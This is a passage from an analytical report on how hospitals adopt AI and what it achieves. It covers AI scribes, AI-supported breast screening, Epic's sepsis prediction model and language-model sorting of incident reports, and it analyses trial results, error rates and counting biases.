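|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Often a patient or another department | The doctor who uses it |
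| Checking the result | Requires a second look at the image | The doctor was present and can correct the draft |
| IT connection | Usually separate from the EHR vendor | Often available through the EHR |
| Device regulation | Needs clearance | Some suppliers say that it does not apply |
| Cost | Applies | Applies |
| Training and local testing | Applies | Applies |

The first row probably matters most, because a doctor can notice within days whether writing notes takes less time, while the benefit of a fracture detector is much harder to see. The advantage of note-writing tools in checking is less certain, because a tired doctor can easily sign a draft that leaves something out.

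Better technology also helped. Suppliers were already developing ambient tools before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Poon and colleagues, citing an executive at one supplier, report that generative AI made the tools ready for the market sooner. Use grew quickly once the tools improved, which supports the executives who blame immature technology. But immaturity cannot fully explain how imaging AI was adopted, because 90% of the same health systems had deployed it in at least some areas. Immaturity seems to limit how widely hospitals use a tool more than whether they start using it.

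Poon and colleagues list affordability, staff readiness, use by trainees and patients' reactions as unresolved barriers to ambient documentation. In autumn 2024, most of the health systems had not yet extended it to every clinic.

### A failure to fix, or justified caution?

Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues treat slow adoption as a failure in delivery. They compare a validated AI tool to a life-saving serum that never reaches the patient, and recommend training, workflow changes and involving users early. The comparison holds only if the tool is as good as the serum. For many imaging products, nobody has shown this, as they imply when they note the lack of studies beyond proof of concept.

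Hospitals that delayed adoption have sometimes been right to wait. In a trial at five NHS hospitals, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, but patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed sooner. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, the delays came after the report, at steps such as CT appointments and clinic slots. Patients would have been little worse off if their hospital had held off on such a tool or spent the money on CT capacity.

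Poon and colleagues also question whether adoption is always slow. They judge that the rate of adoption of ambient documentation compares favourably with that of CT scanners in the 1970s and MRI scanners in the 1980s.

One way to decide between the two readings is to look at how hospitals spent the time. A cautious delay is worthwhile if the hospital learns something while it waits. The English trusts ran some useful checks, including tests on past images and trial periods in which the software's results did not affect care. But they spent much of the delay answering losing bidders, rewriting forms and waiting for committees to meet, which did not help anyone learn whether the tools worked. Many trusts also struggled to collect the baseline figures that would have helped them find out.

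Denmark's Capital Region took only three months to buy and install its mammography tool after testing it, which shows that a careful buyer can be quick. By contrast, MRI software at Sahlgrenska went unused even though the hospital had already paid for it and believed in it.

Caution therefore explains more of the delay before a hospital decides to buy, and failure explains more of the delay afterwards. The evidence about caution is thinner because nearly all the case studies took place in hospitals that had already chosen a tool or invested in AI, so they would miss any hospital that looked at the evidence and declined. Some fairly mundane changes might shorten the delay after the decision to buy. English trusts could accept one another's safety and data-protection forms, networks could pay for a full-time project manager, and NHS England could check that a trust is able to measure results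 before funding it.

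## What trials and deployments show about benefit to patients and staff

The AI tools that perform best have not spread furthest. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model that did badly in independent tests. Breast screening with AI did well in a large randomised trial, but health services are still introducing it. Tools that write notes have spread fastest, although the time they save is modest. This pattern is evidence against the explanation given by most American executives in Poon and colleagues' survey, who blamed slow adoption on immature tools.

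### AI in breast screening

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers at Lund University tested AI software that gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with the software. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups too large to be chance is very probably due to the AI.

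Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

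| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI screening narrowly met that limit. The gap between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard screening could easily be chance, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

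The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found either at screening or in the two years afterwards. Based on the reported percentages, radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Although they found 76 more with AI, only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would have stayed undetected for at least that long without AI.

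Some of those women probably benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them (overdiagnosis). Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, which is consistent with either explanation. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two, because if AI found cancers early, that group should have fewer cancers in later rounds. The trial's published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

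The reduction in reading is the better-established benefit. The tool seems mature, and because breast radiologists are scarce, a screening service has good reason to buy software that cuts reading by 44% with no change in the number of interval cancers.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening and that there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Connecting software was that simple in Denmark's Capital Region, but not at the British hospitals that tried to connect the spine-fracture tool. Gathering evidence also took time. Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the interval-cancer results, so a health service that waited until January 2026 was being careful rather than slow.

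### When detection tools add work

AI saved reading time in the Swedish trial because it took the place of a second radiologist. A tool that only adds marks to an image gives the radiologist more to check. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how clinical AI affects staff. In one of them, a German radiology department introduced a detection tool for prostate MRI scans, and average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Diagnosis improved, and the radiologists did not report a heavier workload.

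That study covered 91 cases in one department and compared readings before and after the tool was introduced, so other changes over that period may have affected the result. The other two imaging studies in the review were more favourable, but one tested 12 trainees in a single session and the other gave no figures for workload. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the imaging evidence as very low.

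Still, the German result is what one would expect when a hospital adds a tool and keeps every existing step. Vestre Viken's radiologists also kept reading every X-ray, but with BoneView, patients no longer had to wait for that reading. In the NHS trial of chest X-rays, reordering the queue did not shorten the wait for a diagnosis. An accurate imaging tool can thus save a great deal of work, save none, or add to it, depending on what the hospital stops doing once it has the tool.

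### Sepsis alerts

Predictive AI can have good accuracy figures and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 without it, so staff who answered all 135 alerts would find sepsis only 30% of the time.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse. Epic, the EHR vendor, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research that found a sensitivity of 33% among admitted patients, with 12% of alerts correct. In the example above, a model with that sensitivity would catch 16 or 17 of the 50 cases.

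Researchers often summarise such models with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and found a value of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results ranged across tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

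One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some of the model's correct alerts gave doctors no new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

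| Per 1,000 patients | With sepsis | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 20% |

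The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but only one in five of its flagged patients had sepsis, mainly because few of its patients developed it. With the first version, between 7% and 14% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff using the new version must check roughly half as many patients for each true case.

The table also counts each patient once, whereas the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff who responded every time would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts. They also advise validating the model locally. The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get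 many more false alarms.

The study may make the new version look better than it is. The researchers left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and these made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The definition also required a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. The new version's alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order both, making the alert more likely to count as correct. The old version ran silently on the same patients, so its alerts could not influence what doctors ordered. The improvement is too consistent for these features of the study to explain all of it, but the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

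This kind of study can show whether a model gives higher scores to the right patients, but not whether those patients do better. In the cases it caught, the model typically flagged sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so that lead could be valuable. But an alert leads to earlier treatment only if someone believes it and acts on it, and at Michigan about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. A hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without alerts to find out how much sooner treatment starts because of them.

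Alerts can also add to their recipients' workload. In a children's emergency department included in Gong and colleagues' review, 40 clinicians reported that their workload rose from 43 to 57 on a 100-point scale after a sepsis alert arrived. Decision aids did better in simulated cases, where one for massive blood transfusion had a workload score of 57.1, compared with 64.5 for a paper protocol. Staff turn to such an aid when they have a decision to make, while an alert interrupts their work.

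Hospitals, which could get the first sepsis model from the company that already supplied their records systems, adopted it despite its poor accuracy. A better version did not quickly replace it. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Time and burnout with note-writing tools

Two randomised trials provide the best evidence on ambient documentation. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or neither for two months from November 2024. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report the other, at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 doctors,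 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in that trial eventually got a tool called Abridge, but they started in three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), did not assign clinicians at random. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom got access to an ambient tool, and compared how working time changed in the two groups. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have the tool, so part of any difference may come from the kind of person who chose it.

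| Study | Tool | Documentation time | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Nabla | 9.5% less per note | Score about 7% better |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | DAX Copilot | 1.7% less per note (may be chance) | Score about 7% better |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Several | 16 minutes less per eight hours of appointments | Not measured |

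UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given the AI scribe Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a saving of 41 seconds. Doctors with no tool also got 18 seconds faster over the same period, so Nabla accounts for about 23 seconds of the saving. That average covers all notes, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 23 seconds came from those visits, Nabla saved nearly 80 seconds in each.

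The 18 seconds are a reason for caution about studies without a comparison group. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports that doctors spent 43 seconds less on documentation per consultation after they got a tool. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days among clinicians at six health systems. Both studies only compared results before and after clinicians started using a tool. If the UCLA researchers had done the same, they would have credited Nabla with almost twice its real effect.

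*A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods* (Olsson, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2026), from the health technology assessment centre in Örebro, Sweden, identifies another weakness in the time figures. The four American trials it examined, including the one at UCLA, left out the time doctors spent correcting a draft in the supplier's app before it reached the EHR. Twenty seconds of corrections per note would cancel most of the saving at UCLA.

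Olsson and colleagues judged two of the trials too flawed to use and the other two, including UCLA's, to be at high risk of bias. Gong and colleagues rated the UCLA trial as low risk, partly on the grounds that it was registered in advance. The registry entry in fact appeared on 27 January 2025, more than three weeks after the trial ended, so Olsson and colleagues have the better case on that point. They also object that about 15% of the doctors assigned a tool never used it. This matters less, because including non-users in the tool's group tends to hide a benefit.

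Evidence that the tools reduce doctors' after-hours work is weak. In Wisconsin, an apparent reduction was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of the data, while the saving in note time persisted after a similar check. Rotenstein and colleagues also found no clear change in after-hours work. In their study, patient numbers fell both for clinicians with a tool and for those without one, but they fell less for those with a tool, who saw about half a patient more per week than expected.

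The effect on burnout is probably real, though its size is uncertain. In a 24-week trial in Wisconsin, participants with the tool reported less exhaustion than a randomly chosen comparison group. But they had volunteered and knew whether they had the tool, so they may have rated their exhaustion lower because they hoped it would help. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, rose only slightly and not significantly. Gong and colleagues pooled three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half. Their estimated range for another hospital is too wide to give much guidance, from a 94% reduction in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase.

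Time savings alone do not explain the relief. Doctors with DAX Copilot reported about as much improvement as those with Nabla, even though DAX Copilot saved no measurable time. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-centre study, also doubts that such modest savings fully account for lower burnout. Ten of the Wisconsin participants said in interviews that they paid more attention to the patient and had less to keep in mind. Not having to type while listening may leave doctors less tired at the end of the day, even if their notes take as long as before.

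### Errors in the notes

Doctors in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally" and were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer numbers from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors assessed 356 of their own drafts in July and August 2024.

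| Type of error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something that was said | 9.3% |
| Showed possible bias against a group of patients | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problem. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not part of the plan. Another said a patient had diabetes, and a third left out a conversation about weight loss and fatigue.

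These errors were in drafts, which doctors are supposed to correct before signing, but it is unclear how reliably they do so. Doctors made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided data. If serious errors were as common in these unedited notes as in the rest, about 8 notes in every 1,000 would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The share of all notes signed with a serious error could be lower, because doctors may leave a note unedited when it is correct, or higher, because a doctor can edit one sentence and overlook a mistake in the next. Omissions are especially easy to overlook, since nothing on the screen looks wrong.

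Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors, so a fair test would compare them with notes written with AI. None of the four trials in the Swedish review made that comparison. The Wisconsin team made a narrower one, in which professional coders rated how well notes supported the diagnoses used for billing. Notes written with AI scored 6.87 out of 10, and other notes scored 5.94. These scores don't measure other kinds of accuracy, such as whether a note gives the right dose.

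### Why note-writing tools spread first

Hospitals adopted ambient tools without waiting for these trials, and most American hospitals that use Epic had one or were installing one five months before the UCLA results appeared. Doctors could judge the tools from the first few drafts. Nearly all the Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed, or would think about leaving, if the hospital took the tool away. Consistent with this, executives rated documentation tools as more successful than diagnostic ones.

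A doctor can quickly check a draft note from an AI tool, because the doctor was in the room. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to examine the patient to learn whether it is false, and gets no signal about cases the model missed. A radiologist may not learn for two years that the software missed a cancer. Hospitals therefore need large studies to find out whether sepsis and imaging tools work. Doctors check a note-writing tool's drafts each time they use it, though with uneven care, which makes it easier for a hospital to start using one without much local testing.

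Managers could also see a financial benefit. The University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 as it expanded the AI tool, and its spending on scribes fell by $4.4 million. Extra income was much smaller, at about $167 per clinician per month in the five-centre study.

A hospital can adopt a tool without changing how its doctors work. UCLA's doctors used their assigned tool in about a third of visits. At the five academic centres, only 32% of those with access used it for at least half their visits. These frequent users saved the most time, 27 minutes per eight hours of appointments. But people who find a tool helpful tend to use it more, so getting everyone to use it more often might not save as much time.

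A pilot in Canada suggests that using AI to write notes does not easily bring benefits when the tool leaves most of the work in place. In *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, half of whom had tried two language models. The models did not listen to sessions, so therapists still had to jot down rough notes for the software to turn into a formal record. They ran into formats that did not match their needs and found the output hard to trust, and much of their paperwork was of kinds the software could not write.

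### How often researchers measured patients' health

Of the studies above, the Swedish screening trial came closest to measuring whether AI made patients healthier, but it used interval cancers as a stand-in for illness and death. The note-writing trials mainly measured doctors' time and well-being. UCLA's researchers recorded one mild safety event. The Wisconsin trial's outcomes included whether patients had a follow-up within two weeks, but no measure of their health. In the general-practice study, patients rated their experience about the same with the tool as without it.

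Such gaps are typical. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and found that only 13 (4.7%) measured workflow or care processes and only four included formal economic evaluations. Their selection favoured publications that mentioned prospective testing, implementation or costs, so the share in the whole field may be lower. Workflow and care processes are only indirect measures of benefit to patients' health. Tests of health itself are rarer, as Lunde's review of devices cleared in the United States showed.

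This is largely because bad outcomes are rare and hard to study. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so the Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 participants and two years of follow-up, and they still could not tell whether AI reduced the number of these cancers. Serious harm from a wrong note is probably also rare, and hard to trace to the note. Time is the easiest thing to study because an EHR automatically records the minutes a doctor spends writing.

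## The argument for monitoring health systems from text

Hospitals already hold written accounts of many of the harms that trials struggle to measure. Supporters of text monitoring want language models to read these accounts and show managers and regulators which failures recur. Their argument is good for finding problems that deserve investigation, but much weaker for judging whether one hospital is safer than another, or safer than it was last year. Small differences in a model's accuracy or in staff's reporting habits can look like large differences in safety.

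### How the idea developed

Panch and colleagues made the general case in 2018, before large language models were widely available. They argued that managing a health system, like treating a patient, involves forming a hypothesis, testing it and acting on the result. Machine learning, they argued, could help with the first two steps by revealing trends that people had missed. They pictured many narrow programs, each helping a human decision-maker with one information problem, and wrote that no other approach offered as much potential without a matching rise in costs.

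The paper gives no figures to support that claim. The existing applications it lists are all for diagnosis and prediction. A few use text, including one that extracts causes of death from death certificates and autopsy reports, but the paper does not single out text as a source of information for managers.

Ramezani, Takian and colleagues (2023), in *Research agenda for using artificial intelligence in health governance*, reviewed research on AI in health-system governance and kept 64 of 3,162 search results. The text they discuss is mostly social-media posts, legal documents and public opinion, which they thought could give governments early warning of health emergencies. Much of their framework describes what AI might do in future.

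In *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems for Population Health*, Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) made the earlier proposal closest to the current one. They wanted software to extract measures of care quality from clinical notes. For example, rheumatologists are supposed to record a score for how active a patient's arthritis is. Some EHRs have no field for this score, so a count based on coded data misses the scores that doctors typed into notes. They acknowledged that few health systems used such software.

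In Sweden, Region Västmanland is working with Västra Götaland, Skåne and others to extend its sorting of incident reports. Anders Krifors, the doctor who led the original study, told AI Sweden that health care has collected "a goldmine of information" but is not using it fully.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption, that hospitals hold a lot of useful text they have no time to read, is well supported. Many American health facilities have tens of thousands of safety reports, according to *Does one size fit all?*, and federal agencies and other bodies hold more than 28 million others. *A large dataset of annotated incident reports on medication errors* describes the volume as more than people can feasibly review. At Stanford Medicine Children's Health, staff spent hours searching a 30-page summary of near misses every week, and some built their own spreadsheets to keep track,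 according to the Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025).

Free text also contains facts that coded data miss. *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform* notes that staff who report an incident rarely tick the boxes for contributing causes, because the categories seldom fit what happened. Shah, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Natural language processing for disease phenotyping in UK primary care records*, studied 2,000 British patients who had heart attacks. The codes in their family doctors' records showed that 19% of the patients had chest pain in the week before the attack, and adding the free text raised this to 27%.

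Magnus Kjellberg, who heads the AI office in Region Västra Götaland, told AI Sweden that health services should be wary of imposing too much structure early, since their ideas about what matters may be wrong. They could collect free text and let AI classify it later. A manager who thinks of a new question in 2028 could then look for the answer in reports from 2024.

Krifors says that language models can now classify reports as well as expert pharmacists. In his team's test, the model agreed with pharmacists far more often on whether a report concerned medication than on the type of error, so whether the claim holds depends on what the model is classifying.

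The argument depends on a model's mistakes not distorting the totals too much and on monitoring not disturbing clinical work, but Krifors and Kjellberg discuss neither. The second assumption is mostly sound, because a program can sort last month's reports overnight without any radiographer or nurse doing anything differently. But clinicians still have to write the reports. In *Beyond the report* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2026), staff of a British maternity service complained of complicated forms, login problems and a lack of protected time for reporting. Monitoring that relies on fuller reports would add to that work, unless the hospital also simplified the form.

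Lorna Bartram of AI Sweden sees Sweden's completed reports as a good place to learn methods that health services can later apply to other text, because the reports are public and can be analysed without patients' identities. This privacy advantage is limited, since Krifors's team still anonymised all its reports before analysing them, and *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* states that data-protection rules prevent the team from publishing the collection.

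Patient records are harder to use. Shah and colleagues used data from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British research database of family doctors' records. Their program processed about 700,000 words in 40 minutes. The database's staff ran it and gave the researchers only the resulting codes and numbers. The database has since stopped collecting free text because of concerns about confidentiality.

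### Do errors matter less in a total?

A total stays accurate only if the mistakes cancel out, which depends partly on how many reports of each kind there are. Västmanland receives about 13,000 incident reports a year. Suppose 6% of them (780) concern medication, and a model identifies these with 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

| | Flagged as medication | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
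| Concerns medication | 741 | 39 | 780 |
| Does not concern medication | 489 | 11,731 | 12,220 |
| Total | 1,230 | 11,770 | 13,000 |

The model sorts 96% of reports correctly, yet it flags 1,230 as being about medication when the true number is 780, which is 58% too many. False alarms far outnumber misses, as they do with sepsis alerts. This happens here because there are almost 16 other reports for each one about medication. False alarms would equal misses only if specificity were about 99.7%. Collecting more reports wouldn't help, because the count would still be 58% too high with 130,000 reports.

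An analyst who knows the model's accuracy can correct the total. If *p* is the true share of reports that concern medication, the share that the model flags is made up of the true cases it catches and the other reports it flags by mistake:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for *p* gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

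Here the flagged share is 1,230 out of 13,000, or 9.46%. The formula gives (0.0946 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.96 − 1), which is 0.0546 / 0.91, or 6%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction works only if the accuracy figures are right for the reports it is applied to. In the next table, the true number is always 780 and sensitivity 95%, but specificity varies. The analyst doesn't know that specificity varies and keeps using 96% for it.

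| Situation | Actual specificity | Reports flagged | "Corrected" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital where the model was tested | 96% | 1,230 | 780 |
| Hospital where reports of falls often list the patient's drugs | 92% | 1,719 | 1,317 |
| First hospital a year later, with a new version of the model | 98% | 985 | 511 |

Medication incidents did not differ between the two hospitals or change at the first over the year, although the second appears to have had nearly 70% more than the first, and the first appears to have cut its own by a third.

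Variations like these are likely in practice. Tamang and colleagues warn that differences in clinical practice and language can greatly affect a model's performance in a new place, and that its accuracy needs continual checking because the data change over time. They had worked with a registry of notes from more than 260 American rheumatology practices, which used over 20 EHR products, and found notes dated from 1800 to 8018. Ambient documentation is also changing how doctors' notes are written, so a count based on notes could change for that reason alone. The Swedish regions will face the same problem when they pool their reports.

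A hospital can measure the model's accuracy on its own reports, but a small test isn't enough. Suppose staff check 200 reports that don't concern medication and find that the model classifies 192 of them correctly. The estimated specificity is 96%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 92.3% and 98.3%. The corrected number of medication reports would then range from about 260 to 1,080.

It may be simpler to have a pharmacist read the 1,230 flagged reports and discard the false alarms. This would leave 741 reports, only 5% below the true number, and take less than a tenth of the work of reading every report. Differences in specificity would then affect the pharmacist's workload but not the final count, though differences in sensitivity would still affect it. Krifors's team suggests a lighter check, in which the model classifies each report several times and a person reads it only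 if the answers differ. That takes less time but would miss any mistake the model makes consistently.

Uncorrected counts can still be useful within one hospital, as long as the model and the style of reporting stay the same. If the true number of medication reports rose by half, from 780 to 1,170, the flagged number would rise by only 29%, from 1,230 to about 1,585, but a manager would see that something had changed.

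### Most errors never reach a report

Even a perfect classifier can count only the incidents that staff report. Krifors's team notes that reporting systems capture about 1% of medication errors, citing *What are incident reports telling us?*, an Australian study by Westbrook, Li and colleagues. Westbrook's team audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. The 1% figure applies only to prescribing errors that were likely to harm patients, of which staff reported 1.3%. They reported only 0.12% of all prescribing errors. The nurses made at least one error in 2,043 of the doses, and nobody reported any of these errors.

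Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, found much the same at two Australian children's hospitals. Staff reported 0.32% of prescribing errors and none of the 2,883 errors in giving medicines, 144 of which had harmed a child.

| Serious prescribing errors | Found by auditors | Noticed by staff | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | 539 | 118 | 7 |
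| Li and colleagues | 2,224 | 580 | 25 |

Staff failed to notice about three-quarters of these errors and reported only about one in twenty of those they did notice. Persuading staff to report more would help, but most errors would still go unreported.

These gaps make reports a poor measure of safety. If staff report 1% of medication errors, then 780 reports represent 78,000 errors. If they began to report 1.5%, the number of reports would rise to 1,170 even if care stayed the same. Of the two Sydney hospitals, audits found fewer errors at the one with more incident reports, so a regulator who used report counts to choose which hospital to inspect would have chosen the wrong one.

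Safety researchers have pointed out the limits of incident reports for years. *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls monthly incident counts "largely uninformative, except as an index of the staff's willingness to report". In *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, Pronovost argues that such systems can't measure error rates, compare organisations or track change over time. Using a language model to sort the reports more accurately would not remove any of these limits.

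The argument for text monitoring survives this objection if the reports are used to learn how and why patients come to harm. Pronovost also says that they can give valuable insight into this. If six nurses on different wards describe confusing the same two syringes, a manager can act without knowing how often it happens. A language model could find those six accounts among 13,000, and it wouldn't matter much if it flagged a few irrelevant ones too.

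Another reply is to monitor patient records as well as reports. Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* describes a study in which the Global Trigger Tool, a method of reviewing records for signs of harm, detected more than ten times as many events as incident reporting did. Both Westbrook et al. and Li et al. call for automated monitoring of hospitals' electronic systems. But patient records are confidential, so they lack the advantage that Bartram described and are harder to obtain than incident reports.

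Reading the notes would also miss some errors. A nurse who gives the wrong dose without realising it won't record the mistake. The Australian researchers stood beside nurses to find errors in how they gave medicines. A program that checks coded prescriptions for wrong doses might catch more prescribing errors than one that reads free text.

### What staff leave out

Staff may also write differently if they know who will read their reports. Beecham and colleagues used AI tools to sort 400 reports from the maternity service by theme and then interviewed 14 of its clinicians. The most common themes in the reports were discrepancies in documentation (29%), communication (26%) and transfers between wards (26%). In interviews, the clinicians described other problems that often went unreported, including bullying, conflicts between colleagues and poor communication with patients who spoke little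 English. Reports were not anonymous, and junior staff in particular feared the consequences of naming a colleague.

A manager who saw only the AI's list would therefore have missed some of the problems that staff found hardest to raise. Beecham and colleagues write that AI analysis amplifies such omissions rather than correcting them. They recommend using it to start discussion, not for surveillance, and adding prompts about language barriers to the form. The latter recommendation counts against Kjellberg's proposal to rely on a blank text box.

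The study covered only volunteers at one hospital who wanted to talk about reporting. It didn't test whether people write differently when they know AI will read their reports, so that worry is reasonable but lacks direct evidence. Monitoring could discourage reporting or encourage it. One midwife had often written recommendations in her reports but couldn't recall ever getting a response. If monitoring led to visible changes, she and her colleagues might report more, and managers would have to remember that a rise in reports could be a good sign.

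### A pattern is not a remedy

Finding a recurring problem doesn't solve it. Clinicians in the maternity service said that when they reported staff shortages, they got generic replies such as "we are recruiting". Their managers would have learned nothing new from an AI summary that put staffing at the top of the list.

Krifors answers that managers need an overview to know whether their remedies work. This is a fair point, but under-reporting complicates it, because a campaign against medication errors may also lead staff to report more of them. The case for text monitoring is stronger when every patient has the document in question and a remedy is already under way. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, used language models to grade 107,000 discharge summaries for an existing project to improve them.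 Nobody has to decide whether to report a discharge summary, so a change in the grades is much easier to interpret.

### Does the law treat it as a medical device?

In the European Union, a program that only counts types of incident for managers is probably not a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, explains the rules in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Under an MDCG decision chart, the software must also do more with data than store, send or simply search them, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients.

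A program that sorts incident reports meets the first condition but not the second. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a consultancy's summary, also places software that only aggregates data for population-level research outside the device rules. The same reasoning applies to counting incidents for a manager, although that isn't quite research.

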